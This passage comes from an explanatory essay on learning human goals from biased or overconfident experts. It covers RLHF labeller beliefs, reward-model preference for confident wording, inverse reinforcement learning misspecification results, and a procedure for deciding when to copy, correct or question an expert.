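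Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car gets through and −1 if it falls, and the safe road is worth 0. A labeller who thinks the car will get through 90 percent of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the car gets through only 40 percent of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and training on her label would lead the car to take a road it should avoid. Similarly, a senior doctor might prefer the answer "wait and watch for warning signs" because she would spot the signs, although the chatbot might miss them.

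Dandekar and colleagues model this by scoring each action according to what the labeller expects the agent to do afterwards, instead of what a perfect agent would do. In a simple setting with noiseless labels, they prove that if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ (delta), the trained agent loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the original error, because the agent may repeat the mistake.

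They also simulated an agent crossing a grid with cliffs. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the simulated labeller had a belief about that share. The table shows the average reward after training:

| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent makes none | Agent makes 30 percent | Agent makes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 30 percent | 1.71 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
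| 50 percent | 3.47 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When labellers overrated an unreliable agent, it learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. But underrating a perfect agent lowered its score far more in this grid. Accurate beliefs weren't always best. An agent that made 10 percent of its moves at random scored 3.11 when the labeller expected perfection and 1.47 when she knew how often it moved at random.

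Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real labellers are influenced in this way by recruiting 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some first saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, each with a faster option and a more cautious one. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, leaving 46 people in each.

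People who had seen the crash chose more cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash may have made some people more cautious about driving in general, though their written comments suggested a lower opinion of this car. The researchers did not train a car on these labels, so only the theory and the simulation support the claim that the labels harm the final system.

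The suggested remedy, which takes little work, is for developers to show labellers a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, including its failures, and to update the sample as training continues. Showing only the successes would manipulate the labels.

### Do reward models favour confident wording?

Overconfidence can also reach a language model through tone. If raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model may learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. In an early test, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached a high or low confidence score to the same answer and compared how reward models rated the two versions. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even for answers that people had rejected. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before.

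Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other adjusts the reward during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average and states 90 percent confidence gains 0.8, while one that scores 1 point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8.

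Both corrections brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. But the adjustment only works if the reward model gives good answers higher scores. If overconfident doctors' choices have trained it to score answers that recommend the ambulance higher, it will reward the chatbot for recommending the ambulance confidently.

Newer reward models still have the bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including some of the best available. All five favoured a wrong answer stated directly over a version that began by admitting uncertainty. When the correct answer included such an admission, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

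Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, then removed that component from its activity. The reward models then favoured direct answers to questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers to the others, with no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. A related correction for stated confidence levels was less reliable. At full strength, it doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one reward model but weakened it in the two that started out best.

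Some of the bias probably comes from people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that reward models give negative scores to hedged statements, and attributes this to a bias against uncertainty in the human data. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read a worker's message and judged whether the worker had placed a puzzle piece correctly. Their ratings averaged 77.6 out of 100 for generic messages and 56.1 for hedged ones.

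However, marking down hedged answers is sometimes correct. Only 36 percent of the pieces in those puzzles were in the right place, so the lower ratings were more accurate. Hedging also helped people catch errors. They accepted 36.4 percent of wrong moves after hedged messages, compared with 78.3 percent after generic ones. Using such ratings as a reward would penalize the language model for the warnings that had helped people.

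Reward models can also exaggerate a slight preference in their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that people whose choices made up a training set had picked an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4 percent of the time. In a controlled test, reward models trained on that data favoured jargon far more than human raters did. The researchers did not test confident wording, but reward models could exaggerate a preference for it in the same way. Retraining the raters would then remove only part of the problem.

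### How correcting one bias can create another

Training with a biased reward model does not always make a language model more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using one of the reward models that had favoured direct answers in the earlier tests. The language model's average stated confidence stayed at about 80 percent. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Leng and colleagues' results, though it comes from only one language model, which had already been instruction-tuned.

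Stated confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues tried to correct a different bias, the tendency of reward models to favour long answers. They subtracted points for length, which shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). Confidence rose to 84 percent, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. One likely reason for the higher confidence is that leaving out hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer.

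Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score based only on a fixed set of test answers cannot reliably show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward for every answer in the set. Training changes which answers the language model gives, and the shifted bias may appear only in the new ones. Developers therefore need to train a language model with the corrected reward and check its answers for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out such a shift.

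Horter and colleagues trained language models with their corrected rewards, but the models only had to choose between A and B, so the tests could not have revealed a change in tone. Current language models rarely signal their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Only 2.1 percent were openly assertive, so most of the errors were plain statements. The models hedged more often when they were wrong, but 36 percent of their hedged answers were right, and 40.2 percent of their unhedged answers were wrong.

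## Deciding whether to imitate, correct or ask

A system that has watched an expert can copy her choices, pursue a corrected version of her goals, or ask her what she wants. The scouting model shows the possible downside of each option. The expert's offers in the model fit two readings: she may be overconfident, with a w of 2 and a k-hat of 0.5, or calibrated, with a w of 4 and a k-hat equal to the true reliability of 0.25.

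Suppose a prospect with a report of 2 costs 1.5. The expert will pay up to 2.0 on either reading, so she buys. If she is overconfident, he is worth only 1.0 to her (2 × 0.25 × 2) and she loses 0.5. A system that copies her also loses 0.5, as does one that wrongly infers a w of 4.

Suppose the next player is a veteran whose quality everyone knows to be 1, and his price is 3. The expert values him at 2 and correctly refuses. The system with a w of 4 values him at 4 and buys him, losing 1. The expert misjudges only players she knows from reports, but the system treats her misjudgement as a higher value on quality and applies that value to every player. A system that copies her has no record of a choice like this one, so it can leave the decision to her.

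Correcting has a risk of its own. If she is calibrated after all, both players are bargains, and a system that has lowered w to 2 turns both of them down. The table adds up the gains and losses from the two choices:

| What the system does | If she is overconfident | If she is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her, and leaves the veteran to her | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Acts on an inferred w of 4 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
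| Acts on a corrected w of 2 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the expert is overconfident, copying her gains 1.5 − 2p on average and correcting her gains nothing, so correcting is better only if p is above 75 percent. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but a developer who thinks an expert is probably biased may still do better by copying her.

### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

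Brill and Wyner suggest that experts may know things they can't put into words, or want things that researchers have left out of their models. General managers may never calculate the odds of finding a star, yet trade as if they valued those odds. Experts in other fields may also be good at things that are hard to formalise, and Brill and Wyner recommend some humility before calling them irrational. A system that copies an expert benefits from this knowledge without anyone having to identify it.

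A system can also copy an expert successfully while being wrong about the expert's goals. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward learned for imitation need not match the expert's true intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. For example, a w of 4 predicts the expert's offers for prospects perfectly and causes problems only when the system uses it for something else.

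But "she may know something we don't" could excuse any choice. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, offer a way to tell when the excuse is plausible. Although many people saw their research traditions as opposed, one concerned with biases and the other with how skilled professionals decide in practice, they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities.

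Years of experience do not guarantee that opportunity. Both drivers in the earlier example travel the same predictable roads, but the one who never looks at the clock can drive for decades without learning that he is wrong about the hill road.

The draft meets neither condition well. Players' careers are hard to predict, and a manager gets few early picks and slow feedback on them, though he can also learn from other teams' picks. An emergency doctor's opportunities to learn vary from one decision to another. She soon learns whether a patient she tested had a blocked artery, but she may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. A system could reasonably trust her more about how to treat the patients she tests than about whom to leave untested.

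These conditions apply to an expert's forecasts, not to his goals. A manager who is bad at predicting careers may still know exactly how much he wants a star. If his forecasts fail the test, that is a reason to stop copying them, but not to replace his goal.

### What would justify a correction

Correcting an expert requires evidence other than the choices in dispute. The most useful evidence is a record of results that the expert's judgement did not influence.

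An explanation based on bias is also more credible if someone predicted the bias before seeing the data, because psychologists have described so many biases that one of them will fit almost any pattern. Massey and Thaler, for example, predicted the overpaying in advance.

Experts may agree that they were wrong once they see the evidence. If a scout compares his old forecasts with the results and says he would now pay less, correcting for his overconfidence gives him what he wants. If he disagrees, he might be dismissing the evidence out of the same overconfidence, or he might know why it is misleading, so his reasons are worth checking. For example, if he says that coaches played someone out of position, the record can show whether they did.

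Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the expert is overconfident. A finding that is three times as likely if she is overconfident raises that to 75 percent, which only just reaches the threshold in the example. A second, equally strong finding raises it to 90 percent, but only if the two findings are independent. Two studies that both value players by veterans' pay might not be, since they could be wrong for the same reason.

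A more cautious method overrules the expert only when every plausible goal agrees that she is wrong. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a game. The system chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst beside the expert's:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \big(E_{\pi}[R] - E_{\text{expert}}[R]\big)$$

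Here 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that the developer considers possible. If the system can copy the expert exactly, it can always score at least zero, so as long as her true reward is in the set, the best policy does no worse than hers and may do much better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea to Syed and Schapire, who showed in 2007 that a system could outperform the human it learned from.

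In the scouting model, a prospect with a report of 2 is worth 1.0 if w is 2 and 2.0 if w is 4. At a price of 1.5, buying him might be better or worse than refusing him, so the cautious system copies the expert. If other evidence showed that w was at most 2.5, he would be worth at most 1.25, and the system would refuse him.

### How a small error can become a large one

A developer who decides to correct for an expert's bias still has to estimate its size, and the estimate will be slightly wrong. Several researchers have studied how much this error matters.

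Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which wrong models of behaviour are harmless when there is unlimited data. A system that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward that recommends the right actions if and only if the expert chooses the truly best action more often than any other and gives every action some chance. The first driver meets this condition even if she makes many random slips. The second driver does not, because he usually takes the flat road although the hill road would suit him better. The doctors who choose the ambulance three times in four also fail to meet it.

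The requirements are stricter if the system has to rank every course of action, not just find the best one. The Boltzmann model then tolerates an error in β but no other error. A model that assumes the expert always acts optimally tolerates no error, even if the system only needs to find the best actions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how error in the inferred reward grows with error in the assumed model of human behaviour. It first shows that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. In the constructed case, the squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

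The construction depends on an imaginary person who behaves oddly only in a tiny region around the actions that the system happened to record. For example, a manager might have a strange habit that affects only bids very close to 1.37, when the one bid in the data is 1.37. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and a real bias wouldn't depend on which actions end up in the data.

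Their second answer is more hopeful. Under two assumptions, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$E\big[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big]$$

θ* stands for the numbers that describe the true reward, and θ̃ is the system's estimate of them. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions π̃ are from the person's actual behaviour π*, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2.

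The bound assumes that a correct model of the person would identify a single reward, and that both the real and the assumed behaviour are "strongly log-concave" in the reward. Roughly, the second assumption means that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone choose vanilla less, raising it further can't make her choose vanilla more. Many natural biases satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that does not. They warn that relying on the bound when its assumptions fail could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

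They also apply the bound to false beliefs, the kind of error that overconfidence produces. If Δ is the largest error in the person's beliefs about what an action will lead to, then

$$E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})\big] \;\leq\; \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With two actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, the multiplier is 400. The bound is therefore reassuring about the direction, since better beliefs lower it, but it is often too loose to say how large the error will be.

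Experiments gave better results than the bound guarantees. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. As the researchers moved their assumed model of the pilot from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

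The scouting model also improves smoothly, since the inferred w moves steadily towards the true one as the assumed k-hat approaches 0.5.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, when a system considers every possible reward function, nearly correct beliefs about what the expert expects to happen do not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that such beliefs would be enough. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the system is wrong by any amount about the expert's expectations, it cannot guarantee any error bound smaller than 0.5, a distance they describe as very large.

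Suppose a system thinks that a manager sees a 20 percent chance that a prospect will become a star. If 80 were added to the manager's reward for every star and 20 subtracted for every failure, the average change at those odds would be 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0. The system would therefore expect the same behaviour with either reward, and couldn't tell from his choices which one he has. If the true chance is 19 percent, the change lowers the value of the prospect by 1. The system would be equally unable to detect a change 1,000 times as large, which would lower the value by 1,000.

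The theorem applies to any model of behaviour that ignores changes like this one, including the Boltzmann model and most other sensible models. A similar theorem covers errors about how heavily a person discounts the future. This is a problem for the draft, where trades imply an enormous discount rate that may come from a rule of thumb. A third theorem shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

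The two groups disagree partly because they measure different things. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which Skalse and Abate argue can mislead. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way without changing which actions are best, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its opposite even though the two rank actions in reverse order. The objection matters less in the scouting model, where w has a fixed unit, the price of a point of quality.

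They also allow different sets of rewards. The scouting model can't add 80 for a star and subtract 20 for a failure, because w is the only unknown part of its reward. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could remove the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still included. For the draft, this is a reason to estimate a few numbers within sensible limits rather than let a system search for any reward that fits. But if a manager cares mainly about stars and the model has no number for that, even the reward that fits best will be wrong.

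Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that nobody will realistically eliminate errors in models of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still leads to a well-defined reward, but this may not be the person's own. A precise and stable estimate therefore does not show that the correction for overconfidence was right.

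*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the most encouraging recent result. If some reward close to the true one fully explains a mistaken expert's behaviour, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the expert does. This applies to an expert who is slightly wrong about the goal, but it gives little reassurance about the scout, because the reward that explains her offers has a w of 4, twice the true value.

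### How much Miami would have to want a star

The Miami trade shows how much can depend on the goal when nobody disputes the odds. On Brill and Wyner's scales, trading up for the 3rd pick lowered Miami's average surplus from 2.40 to 1.02 and raised its chance of an elite player from 0.639 to 0.893. They suspect that the best goal combines the two. If a manager gives a weight of α (alpha) to the elite chance and 1 − α to surplus, trading up pays when

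$$0.254\,\alpha > 1.38\,(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha > \frac{1.38}{1.38 + 0.254} \approx 0.84$$

A manager would have to put more than about 84 percent of the weight on finding an elite player. That sounds extreme, and a system might treat it as evidence that Miami made a mistake.

However, the 84 percent depends on the choice of units. Brill and Wyner set the value of the first pick at 1 on both scales, and the first pick has a high chance of producing an elite player but an unimpressive surplus. Setting the 12th pick at 1 instead divides the surplus figures by 1.51 and the elite figures by 0.538. The same trade, with the same odds, would need a weight of only about 66 percent.

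The underlying exchange rate does not change. Miami's trade makes sense if the manager values the first pick's chance of an elite player at more than 5.4 times the first pick's average surplus (1.38 divided by 0.254). A developer who wants to know whether he does should ask him how many dollars of average surplus he would give up to raise the chance of getting an elite quarterback by one percentage point.

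### Who may call a choice a mistake

Economists have argued about this for years, because policies that protect people from their mistakes need some way to identify those mistakes. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to rely on choices as far as possible. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices conflict between settings, the method leaves the options unranked, unless there is separate evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing in one of the settings. An analyst can then set aside the choices she made in that setting.

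This rule is cautious and would often leave a system with no answer. It would also rely mostly on the evidence of misunderstanding. A scout who overpays for prospects year after year is consistent, so his choices alone would support paying the high price.

Kőszegi and Rabin go further and allow for a mistaken belief when they infer what a person wants, as in their coin-betting example. This inference is only as reliable as the assumptions used to identify the mistake.

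Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, which they call preference purification. It treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and assumes that removing the errors would uncover an existing, complete set of preferences. They find this picture implausible both as psychology and as philosophy.

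Their objection is strongest where there is no fact for the person to be wrong about. Someone might prefer an elite player when a newspaper describes the draft in terms of championships, but prefer surplus when an accountant describes it in terms of the salary cap. There may be no true weighting of the two for a system to recover.

Correcting a scout's overconfident forecasts is much easier to justify than correcting how much he values the players. If he forecasts that a group of players will be 10 points better than average and they turn out to be 5 points better, he is wrong by a standard he accepts, because he was trying to predict how good they would be. We can say this without assuming that he has a perfectly rational inner self.

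Even here, the model's description of the scout without his overconfidence is partly a guess, because it assumes that he would keep the same w if he learned that his reports were half as reliable as he thought. He might instead lose interest in drafting young players, or hire better scouts. The only good way to find out is to show him the evidence and see what he does.

The scout may also be the wrong person to ask. Hong and colleagues observe that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn. A general manager who trades to protect his job may not be making a mistake, but the owner does not share that goal. Similarly, a doctor with a real fear of being sued may keep a patient in hospital overnight, but it is the patient who has to stay there.

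### Asking a question that separates the readings

A system that can't tell whether an expert is overconfident can keep both possibilities open and ask a question she would answer differently in each case. Another offer for a prospect wouldn't help, because she would pay the same either way. Offering her the veteran would be much more informative, because at a price of 3 for one known point of quality, she would refuse if her w is 2 and buy if it is 4.

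Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a standard formula to choose such questions. The system picks the question Q whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q}\ \Big(H(w) - E\big[H(w \mid \text{answer to } Q)\big]\Big)$$

H is again entropy. If w is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking about another prospect removes none of it, and asking about the veteran removes all of it if the expert never slips.

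Real experts make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, an expert with a w of 2 buys the veteran 27 percent of the time and one with a w of 4 buys him 73 percent of the time, so one answer removes only about 0.16 of the one bit of uncertainty about w. Asking about a veteran with 10 points of quality at a price of 30 would remove nearly the whole bit, because the loss from a mistake would be ten times as large. This larger question works only if the expert values the tenth point as much as the first, and an expert who wants stars may not.

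Merker and colleagues study a robot taught by a person who paid attention to some parts of a task and neglected others. For instance, someone teaching the robot to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot uses an existing method to work out which features the person taught badly. It then discards what it learned about those features, keeps what it learned about the rest, and asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. Because the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the neglected features, the formula the robot uses to choose questions automatically leads it to ask about them.

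In simulations, this earned 13 percent more reward after five questions than the standard approach, which starts from everything the robot learned, including the errors. The largest advantage was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one of the harder setups. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study of 12 people, the better starting point and the explanation each improved what the robot learned, and combining them improved it further. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

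However, the study gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features. In the simulations, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a badly taught one, it discarded good information and performed worse until the person's answers had replaced it. Explanations could also become counterproductive after many questions, because people who focused on one feature gave the robot no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the feature she had been told to watch.

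An overconfident scout needs different questions from a distracted teacher. The system should discard the w it inferred from the scout's offers for prospects and ask her about players of known quality, or about gambles with stated odds, so that she doesn't have to forecast anything. Drawing more attention to the scouting reports will not help if she already trusts them too much.

If w could be anywhere between 1 and 4, the system can start by asking whether she would pay 2.5, the midpoint, for one known point of quality. If she refuses, w is below 2.5, and the next question is whether she would pay 1.75. Each answer halves the range, so if she makes no mistakes, the range is less than 0.1 wide after five answers.

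The earlier table also shows when a question is worth her time. A system that asks first makes neither purchase if she is overconfident, gaining 0, and both if she is calibrated, gaining 1.5. If the two cases are equally likely, it gains 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for copying her, so the answer is worth up to 0.25. The answer is worth up to 0.375 at a 75 percent chance of overconfidence, and almost nothing when the system is already almost certain either way. These gains are small for one pair of choices, but a single answer can guide hundreds of pairs.

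### A decision procedure

The following order puts the cheapest and safest steps first:

1. Decide whose goals the system should serve. If the expert works for someone else, ask that person too.
2. If the system will face only familiar choices and the expert's results are good enough, copy her.
3. For new kinds of choices, estimate how far her forecasts deserve trust and how far she trusts them. Keep a range for each number, and a list of the goals she might have.
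4. Work out the best action under every combination that remains plausible. If they all agree, take that action, even if the expert would not.
5. If they disagree, ask the question that best separates them, provided that the answer is worth more than the expert's time.
6. If nobody can answer, copy her on familiar choices and leave unfamiliar ones to people. Correct her only if the probability that she is biased exceeds the threshold set by the costs of being wrong in each direction.

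Under this procedure, a system could moderate a general manager's forecasts once old scouting reports showed they were too extreme. It would not replace his interest in stars with an interest in surplus unless he or the owner said he wanted surplus.

A correction also needs to be checked against results that were not used to estimate it. A developer could estimate k from drafts up to 2015, correct the forecasts for later drafts, and fit a line to those players' results against the corrected forecasts. If the correction is right, the slope should be close to 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the forecasts are still too extreme, and a slope of 2 would mean that the correction has shrunk them too far. Holding out whole drafts is better than holding out individual trades, since trades in the same year may follow the same chart. This check covers only the forecasts. To check w, the developer needs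 to hold out some of the expert's choices among players of known quality.

The second check uses simulated experts because nobody can observe a real person's true reward, which is also why Chan and colleagues used them. The developer sets the simulated managers' goals and can see whether the system recovers them. The set should include an overconfident manager who wants surplus, a calibrated one who wants stars and one who follows The Chart. If the system "corrects" the calibrated manager, it will do the same to real ones. The developer should also give some managers a stronger or weaker bias than the system assumes, and check that the error in the inferred goal grows gradually with the mismatch.

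Finally, the experts should review what the corrected system would do. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining them with other sources of data, and using training methods that allow for errors in the reward. A review is most informative in cases where the corrected system and the expert disagree most. A developer could show a manager pairs of past trades, one he would have made and one the system would have made, without saying which is which, along with accurate odds for the players involved. If he keeps choosing his own trades despite seeing the odds, overconfidence is no longer a good explanation, and the system has probably corrected something he wanted.
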